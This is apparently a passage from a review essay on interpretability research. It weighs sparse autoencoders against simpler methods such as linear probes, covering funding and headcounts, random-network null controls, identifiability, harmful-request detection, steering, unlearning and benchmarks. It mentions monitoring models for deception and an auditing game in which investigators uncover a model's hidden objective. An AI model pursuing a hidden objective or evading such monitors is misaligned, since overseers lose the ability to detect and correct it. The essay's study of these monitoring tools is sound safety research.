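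Adding up the rows would count many researchers more than once, because they work on several agendas. On the review's website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers using simple tools on concrete safety problems, has the same estimate and the same ten names as *Other interpretability*. One of the ten is the philosopher David Chalmers, so the names are a poor guide to who is building practical monitoring tools.

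If the estimates are roughly right, about as many people were monitoring concepts, often with probes, as were working on SAEs. The SAE researchers had four times as many listed outputs. This may be because improvements to SAEs are relatively easy to publish, but it may just as well be because of how the team sorted the papers. The claim that SAEs crowded out probes gets some support from the output counts but very little from the headcounts.

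These headcounts also cannot show how many SAE researchers came through training programmes such as MATS, or what those researchers would have worked on if their mentors had preferred another method.

### Grants and investment

The figures for money are worse. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding in 2023–4 for some agendas. Interpretability work at EleutherAI had about $2.6 million, and research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm, had $737,000. Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops during training, had about $700,000. For SAEs, the review gives only a guess, "Millions?". It describes their funders as "everyone, roughly", and names the leading AI companies and two charitable grant-makers in AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy.

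A year later the team had stopped compiling funding figures. The 2025 entries still list government funders, but not the amounts they gave. The UK's AI Security Institute is listed for work on detecting lies, and the US National Science Foundation for work on extracting what a model knows. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed among the funders of SAE research and also paid for the review.

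Better grant records would help only partly, because a large part of the spending on SAEs probably took place inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as salaries and computing time. Outsiders could not measure it without those companies' internal budgets, broken down by method. Private investment is equally hard to assign to a method. The 2024 review lists a start-up selling an interpretability tool that had announced $425,000 from investors and charities. Goodfire, another for-profit company on the list, has worked on SAEs, but its investors are also paying for products and for research on other methods, so even an exact total for such companies would not show how much was spent on SAEs.

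### Measuring influence

Papers, people and money are inputs to a field. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what other researchers gained from interpretability research. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers papers from 2018 to 2023 and a survey from spring 2024, and because it includes all research on interpreting and analysing language systems, of which SAEs were then a small part.

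One citation study collected every paper from the two leading conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP, and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences increased from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject area that existed throughout that period. They were also well cited. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability work seemed to come from outside the subfield, although this finding partly depends on a classifier that guessed each paper's subject.

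A citation doesn't show that a paper changed what people build. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to the citation database that Mosbach and colleagues used. They concluded that the most influential work in language processing acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. But among papers outside the subfield that draw heavily on well-known interpretability work, over a third propose new methods.

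In the survey, 133 of 138 respondents considered this research important. Most thought progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than those who didn't. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that they may be judging the average paper, while others mostly read the best ones. The sample was far from random, because 41% were PhD students, only five were full professors, and people who dislike interpretability may not have bothered to answer.

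One respondent objected that the questions were about whether interpretability was useful at all. Research can have some benefit and still be a poor use of limited time and money.

### When is growth over-investment?

The same objection applies to counts of papers and people. Suppose that *n* researchers work on SAEs and *m* work on probes, and let *S*(*n*) and *P*(*m*) stand for the value of what each group produces. There is over-investment in SAEs, relative to probes, if moving one person across would increase the total:

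$$P(m+1)-P(m) \;>\; S(n)-S(n-1)$$

The counts give rough estimates of *n* and *m* but no information about *S* or *P*, which are harder to estimate. The relevant quantity is the contribution of the last person to join, which can be quite different from the average. SAEs might have been well worth the time of ten researchers and a waste of time for the hundredth, or the hundredth might have found a use that the others had missed.

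Someone who backed SAEs in early 2024 had to act on what was known then, and a sensible bet can still fail. If SAEs had, say, a one-in-five chance of making dangerous behaviour visible inside a model, it might have been worth having many researchers work on them, even though they would probably fail. Part of the value of the work was finding out whether they could do it. This defence is weaker if a quick comparison with probes could have provided much of the same information before so many people joined.

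DeepMind's team suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, based on how SAEs had performed against simpler methods. Rising paper counts are not evidence for or against that judgement. Assessing it requires looking at the experiments and having some idea of what the same researchers would otherwise have been doing.

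## Tests against random networks and random features

Researchers can run null controls without a practical task or agreement about what makes an explanation good. They have done so for most of the main interpretability methods, including SAEs, usually by giving a network random weights and sometimes by randomising the labels or part of the tool instead.

### What a null control measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on a trained language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative with an accuracy of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.50, so the finding looks like a gain of 0.30. The researcher then gives the network random weights, trains a new probe on it, and gets 0.72. The finding shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08:

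$$0.80-0.50=0.30,\qquad 0.80-0.72=0.08$$

A random network can score this well because words such as "awful" and "superb" enter it as different vectors, and random layers scramble these vectors but keep them distinct. The probe learns which scrambled vectors go with which kind of review. Only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that training helped the network represent sentiment.

A single random network might score well or badly by luck, so it is better to make several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

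$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold if none of them matches the trained network, since *p* is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference there. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

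Another experiment used probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The control kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38%. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The choice of control matters, because randomising the word vectors too would have measured what the whole model had learned.

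### Saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues ran two controls on saliency maps in 2018. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when the whole network was random. Maps from GradCAM and the plain gradient, which is the original saliency method, did change.

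Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies a kind of gradient by the input image, so the outline of the image shows through. A bird was still visible in its maps after much of the network had been randomized. But the maps also show whether each pixel counts for or against the class. When the researchers included these signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately, which someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed.

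In the other control, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network could not have learned what distinguishes a nought from other digits, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They point out that if an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

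Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomises the weights. One randomisation test is therefore not enough to call a method valid or invalid. But the failure on ordinary photographs still matters to anyone who wants to use the maps on such photographs.

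At least some researchers adopted the control as normal practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new type of image classifier, includes the weight test as a routine check on its own maps.

### Probes and random labels

A probe has weights of its own, and a powerful one can learn a task that the network never learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network unchanged and trained probes on random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

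On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a task about grammatical links between words, the flexible probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. Flexible probes were at least as popular as linear ones at the time.

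The control also cast doubt on the common practice of comparing layers by probe accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes might do better on the first layer simply because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

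A weakness of the control is that a high score can reflect the activations as well as the probe, because the random labels depend only on the word and activations usually carry much information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74% on the random labels. It was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other experiments indicated the opposite.

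Researchers have since adapted the idea to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on internal states from different points in a model's written-out reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

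### SAEs on networks with random weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried an SAE on a one-layer model with shuffled weights and found the result reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each normal model, on copies with random weights, and on the model before training. They also trained SAEs on the normal model while feeding it a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so that there was nothing consistent to find.

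They then took 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether the relevant words in a passage had been marked correctly. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version given random vectors scored near chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations about equally well. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found with a single layer.

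Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, like many of the features in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things. A feature for the word "file" is easy to describe and the description is easy to check, so it can get an excellent score even if the network has learned nothing.

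This result undermines the score more than it undermines SAEs. Heap and colleagues originally called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the newer title is about the metrics, and they say SAEs may well capture something extra in trained models. However, automated scores of this kind had been one of the main arguments for SAEs since the paper by Huben and colleagues.

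Why would an SAE find anything at all in a random network? Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are already sums of a few directions from a long list, **x** = **Dz**, where the columns of **D** are the directions and most entries of **z** are zero. If the layer multiplies by a random matrix **W**, the output is

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed but **z** has not, so the output is still a sum of a few directions and an SAE can still look for them. Language may already have roughly this form because most words and topics are rare. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random layers make activations sparser, and left open which explanation matters more. Other researchers had found that SAEs did considerably better on trained chess-playing models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess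 concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are.

### SAEs with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. Their tests on artificial data had already shown that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs missed most of the known features, and those they found were almost all among the most common. Making every feature equally common fixed this only for TopK. In that test, BatchTopK accounted for about 67% of the variance but found just 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK allows only a fixed number of active features per input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left less room for other solutions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language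 models.

For the real models, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. An SAE stores its directions in its second half, the decoder. The frozen-decoder version kept its random directions fixed during training. The frozen-encoder version kept its random encoder weights fixed and learned only its directions and the thresholds for activating features. In the soft-frozen version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

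They scored every SAE on several measures. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict, from a feature's description, which passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing swaps feature values between two inputs to change one fact and leave others alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

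The handicapped SAEs came surprisingly close: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these headline figures take the best handicapped version for each measure, and no single version did well on everything. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
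|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per version, the significance tests had little power, so the remaining comparisons aren't good evidence that the versions are equal. Still, the differences are small. In the table, the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22 on sparse probing but beats the frozen decoder by only 0.03. On a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so that score could hardly be used to tell a good SAE from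 a bad one.

There is an obvious objection to the soft-frozen version, which is that a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction of length 1 that keeps 0.8 of itself along its starting point can have a component at right angles to it as large as

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training that brought a direction to 0.6 with a real feature would therefore have captured a great deal about that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the SAE's 73,728 directions could reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this is the chance of pointing exactly at the feature, so it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6.

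They chose a minimum similarity of 0.8 because they had noticed that SAEs improve quickly early in training and change little afterward. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after a twentieth of its training, against 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. With a stricter minimum of 0.95, the component at right angles can be at most 0.31, yet sparse probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. A completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.669 on sparse probing, so the objection fails for that test, since the directions didn't need to move at all. But the same SAE scored only 0.562 on causal editing. The objection is largely right there, and the small movements that the soft-frozen version allows seem to account for much of its performance.

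Another problem is that freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. Interpretability and sparse probing depend mainly on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen-encoder version is the fairer null for those measures. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, which was worse than the frozen-decoder version, but it still had well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. They present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, which seems right.

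### Several explanations for one network

A method can pass these controls and still give an explanation that is no better than many others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations can single out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of an explanation that isn't identifiable. A network has an input that is 0 or 1 and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the network still gives the right output, which suggests that A is the circuit responsible. But setting A to 0 gives the same result, which suggests that B is. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because A and B are equally small.

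Another experiment can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out B as the whole circuit. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out A alone. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts all the results. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and even a single circuit was consistent with several accounts of which logical steps its neurons carried out.

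Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. The usual test is to replace part of the network's activity with activity from a different input and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and each passed perfectly in several different places in the network.

These are toy networks, and no one can run an exhaustive search on a language model. But large networks have more redundant components, so there is little reason to expect them to be less ambiguous. Researchers have found cases where removing a component that seemed important changed little, because other parts compensated. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But someone who hopes to make a model safe by disabling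 the circuit for some behaviour has more reason to worry that another circuit can produce it.

The search for algorithms becomes easier still if the researcher can choose freely how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this translation is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. They then tested this on a task where a model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave something to someone, and must work out that the recipient is Mary. With a flexible enough translation, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task 100% of the time, as did the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

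Hewitt and Liang had found much the same problem with probes, which can do the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. The proof by Sutter and colleagues does not refute most published research of this kind, because that research uses linear translations, for which the proof does not hold. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. One hopeful sign is that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the complexity needed may indicate something about what a network has learned.

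### What *The Dead Salmons* recommends

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, takes its title from a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show activity. It separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, dataset or settings, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for it.
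- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for instance, a probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it.

More data and standard statistical corrections reduce estimation error, and null controls catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. Non-identifiability, where several explanations predict the same data, is harder to fix because more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Researchers must either narrow the range of explanations they allow or find new interventions for which the explanations predict different results. Narrowing the range is risky because a researcher can favour one explanation by excluding its rivals.

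The paper calls non-identifiability the common root of the field's failures, which seems too sweeping. Guided Backpropagation failed its test because its maps did not depend on the weights, and the random networks of Heap and colleagues scored well because the scoring system gives simple features high scores. Both failures are better described as measuring the wrong thing. The claim about non-identifiability fits circuits and algorithms much better.

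Its proposed reporting steps are fairly ordinary in other sciences. Researchers should state which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, what sort of explanation they would accept and how they measure error. They should report how well the best explanation fits and how much it varies between runs, and compare that explanation with suitable nulls. If several explanations fit, they should report them all. They should also say whether they are describing a network, predicting its behaviour or making a claim about causes.

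The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The exemption is sensible but leaves a loophole, because much of the early work on SAEs was exploratory and people relied on it anyway. Some researchers would prefer to skip the statistics and judge methods by their usefulness. The paper replies that a practical benchmark without a null control or an uncertainty estimate can also produce false discoveries.

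### The age and cost of these controls

None of these tests required a recent invention. Alain and Bengio probed untrained layers in 2016, language researchers were comparing probes with random baselines by 2018, and Adebayo and colleagues described their tests that year as easy to implement and applicable to any explanation method. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations takes almost no computing time. A null control for an SAE takes more because it usually means training another SAE, but Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one GPU for each of theirs. Anyone can download untrained versions of the Pythia models to use as random networks.

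Training a second SAE for the largest commercial models would have been expensive, so it would have been natural to run the control on a small model instead. But Heap and colleagues found the clearest difference between trained and random networks in small models, so the cheapest version of the control was also the most likely to reassure people.

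## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

An SAE could pass every null control and still be a poor choice for a practical task. Yet for more than a year after the first SAE papers, hardly anyone compared SAEs with the alternatives on such tasks. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped and two in which they had not. Several larger comparisons appeared in the first three months of that year.

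### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether its work on SAEs was worthwhile. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with something as hard as exposing deception, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that could be scored objectively, mattered to other people, and seemed to suit SAEs, and chose detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model complies.

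The researchers trained probes on 4,046 harmful and innocent requests, some of them disguised so that the wording would be a poor guide to whether they were harmful. For example, an innocent request might ask the model to count the words in an alarming sentence. The main test was out-of-distribution, meaning that its 3,850 requests came from other collections and included disguises absent from the training set. This kind of test matters for monitoring because people who want to misuse a model will keep changing their wording.

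The team expected ordinary linear probes to do better on familiar requests, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it can use every number in the activation vector, including numbers that go with harmful requests only by accident. An SAE probe uses only the strengths of *k* chosen features. When feature *i* is active, its strength is **w**ᵢ·**x** + *b*ᵢ, where **w**ᵢ is a list of encoder weights and *b*ᵢ is an offset. While all *k* features are active, a probe that gives them weights *a*ᵢ therefore computes

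$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i z_i=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\mathbf{w}_i\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x}+\text{constant}$$

This is also a linear probe, but its direction has to be a mixture of *k* directions from the encoder. The restriction makes it harder to fit the training data, but it might also rule out the accidental patterns if the features stand for real concepts, such as violence or danger.

Instead, the dense probe generalized better than the SAE probes. Smith and colleagues scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. No probe on a single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did well on new requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution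 test.

The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on general text rather than conversations. The team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Retraining them from scratch on chat data made little further difference.

In another experiment, the team dropped the restriction to a few features and trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. The SAE was discarding information about harmful intent that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests. This is probably the most informative result, because it does not depend on the theory that probes with few features generalise better.

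The dense probe was already almost perfect on this task, so an SAE probe could at best match it. With five features, the SAE probes had closed most of the gap, although a small one generally remained. The experiment shows that this task doesn't require an SAE, but it can't show how SAEs would perform on a task where linear probes fail.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

Any single task might happen to suit one method. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They expected SAEs to lose when clean data was plentiful, so they also tested four harder conditions:

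- little data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced classes, with as little as 5% of the examples in one of them
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped
- test examples that differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language

Their main test imitated an engineer who has five standard methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks. The engineer tries them all, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the collection and measured the change:

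$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines and SAEs})-\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines})$$

The difference can be negative, because the method that scores best on the validation set can do worse on new data. With plentiful data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Performance did not improve meaningfully with little data or unbalanced classes either. The validation set is misleading in the other two conditions, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both.

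A plausible feature can mislead. One described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it had been responding to the English words. Discarding features that seemed irrelevant to a task helped on two of three tasks, but far too little to make up for the change in the data.

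Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels posted more favourable early results after a two-week research sprint, then later added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". The paper shows how this happened with multi-token probes, which read a whole prompt instead of only its last token. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that multi-token SAE probes slightly beat their baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still read only the last token. After they built a linear probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

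Anthropic's researchers had also given their baseline a multi-token version, by taking the largest value of each activation anywhere in the prompt. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly even though it used the same procedure as the new method.

However, their disagreement with more positive work isn't fully explained. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE classifiers beat baselines that read only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that both studies tried combining tokens, so that step alone can't account for the difference. Settling the matter would require studies that use the same model, data, features and classifier.

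Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs, which had taken up much of the field's effort in 2024, did slightly better on ordinary probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Steering

Some of the excitement about SAEs came from steering, or changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, as Anthropic had done with a Golden Gate Bridge feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published SAE feature labels, and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each concept.

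A method had to detect a concept in a text and also make the model bring the concept into its answers. For the second task, another language model gave each answer between 0 and 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the user's instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method can't do well by forcing a concept into nonsense. The average results were:

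| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

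Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. It steered slightly better than SAEs, winning 58.7% of direct comparisons. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, won 94.5%. Linear probes steered worse than SAEs, since a direction that is good for recognising a concept can be poor for producing it.

The detection scores reflect the quality of the feature labels as well as the SAEs. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of its published label, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They attributed the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the automatic labelling, which tends to miss abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so this was a fairly easy test.

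In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels for SAE features. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts, and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. SAEs steered much better with these labels and came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several of the site's forums, but they still did worse than prompting.

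This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is loose. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper instead of running LoRA on their own concepts, which seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested the concepts that the SAE handles best, whereas an engineer usually needs a method that works for a particular concept. Still, the experiment shows that *AxBench* had understated how well SAE features can steer. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature does than for building products.

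### Unlearning and a common benchmark

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities alone. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAEs to try to remove dangerous biology knowledge. They looked for features that were active much more often on biology texts than on ordinary ones, and forced those features to negative values whenever they activated. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this worked less well than existing methods. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more favourable to the approach, so the question may still be open.

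*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included the unlearning test among eight measures and scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Better scores on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction error, did not reliably mean better scores on the others. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but clearly better at keeping different concepts apart. In most other designs, adding features improved reconstruction but worsened the separation of concepts.

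The sparsity penalty helps explain why. If an SAE has one feature for pigs and another for mammals, every mention of a pig should activate both. But the SAE can reduce the penalty by learning "mammals except pigs" instead of "mammals", so that only one feature is active. The second feature then looks like a mammal detector but misses pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. The exceptions can be harder to explain than this one. For example, a feature for words that start with S might miss 5% of them for no obvious reason. Someone relying on such a feature to monitor a model would not know which cases it missed.

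*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with one another, and acknowledges that other methods do better on several of its tasks, which it keeps for variety. David Chanin, one of the benchmark's creators, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. On artificial data, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained.

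Chanin then trained four similar SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the four with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. With many of the other scores, a researcher who ran the test once would have chosen the best SAE largely by luck. The most reliable measure was a probing test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Both faulty measures had favoured Matryoshka SAEs, but so had three others, so there is still some evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better.

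### Where SAEs have helped

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues prepare the experiment in which SAEs lost to a linear probe. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by using the punctuation. The team removed this and similar clues before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same clues and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

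Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that responded to full stops separated the two fairly well, because the AI texts were more likely to end with one. In a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, another feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and often the labels were wrong. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

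Both discoveries were possible without an SAE. The researchers ran a linear probe over a large body of text, saw that it was most active on punctuation, and reached the same conclusion about the AI texts. A linear probe also identified the mislabelled sentences. The SAE feature was much more accurate than the probe on those sentences. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the rest.

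SAEs kept some practical advantages. Researchers can look up labelled features on an existing website, and an SAE can reveal several problems in a dataset at once, whereas a probe gives a single direction. An SAE for one model can also help clean data meant for another. Getting the same answer with less work is useful, though none of these experiments measured the time saved.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described an auditing game in which investigators had to discover a model's hidden objective. SAEs at first looked like a very good tool for this, but Marks later listed the game among several cases where a simple baseline had also done well. Investigators could also search the training data by meaning. In another case, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. Marks and colleagues had removed the bias by having people pick out the SAE features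 related to gender, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it seemed. Picking out SAE features might still help where no such shortcut exists, because it doesn't need labelled examples of the unwanted concept.

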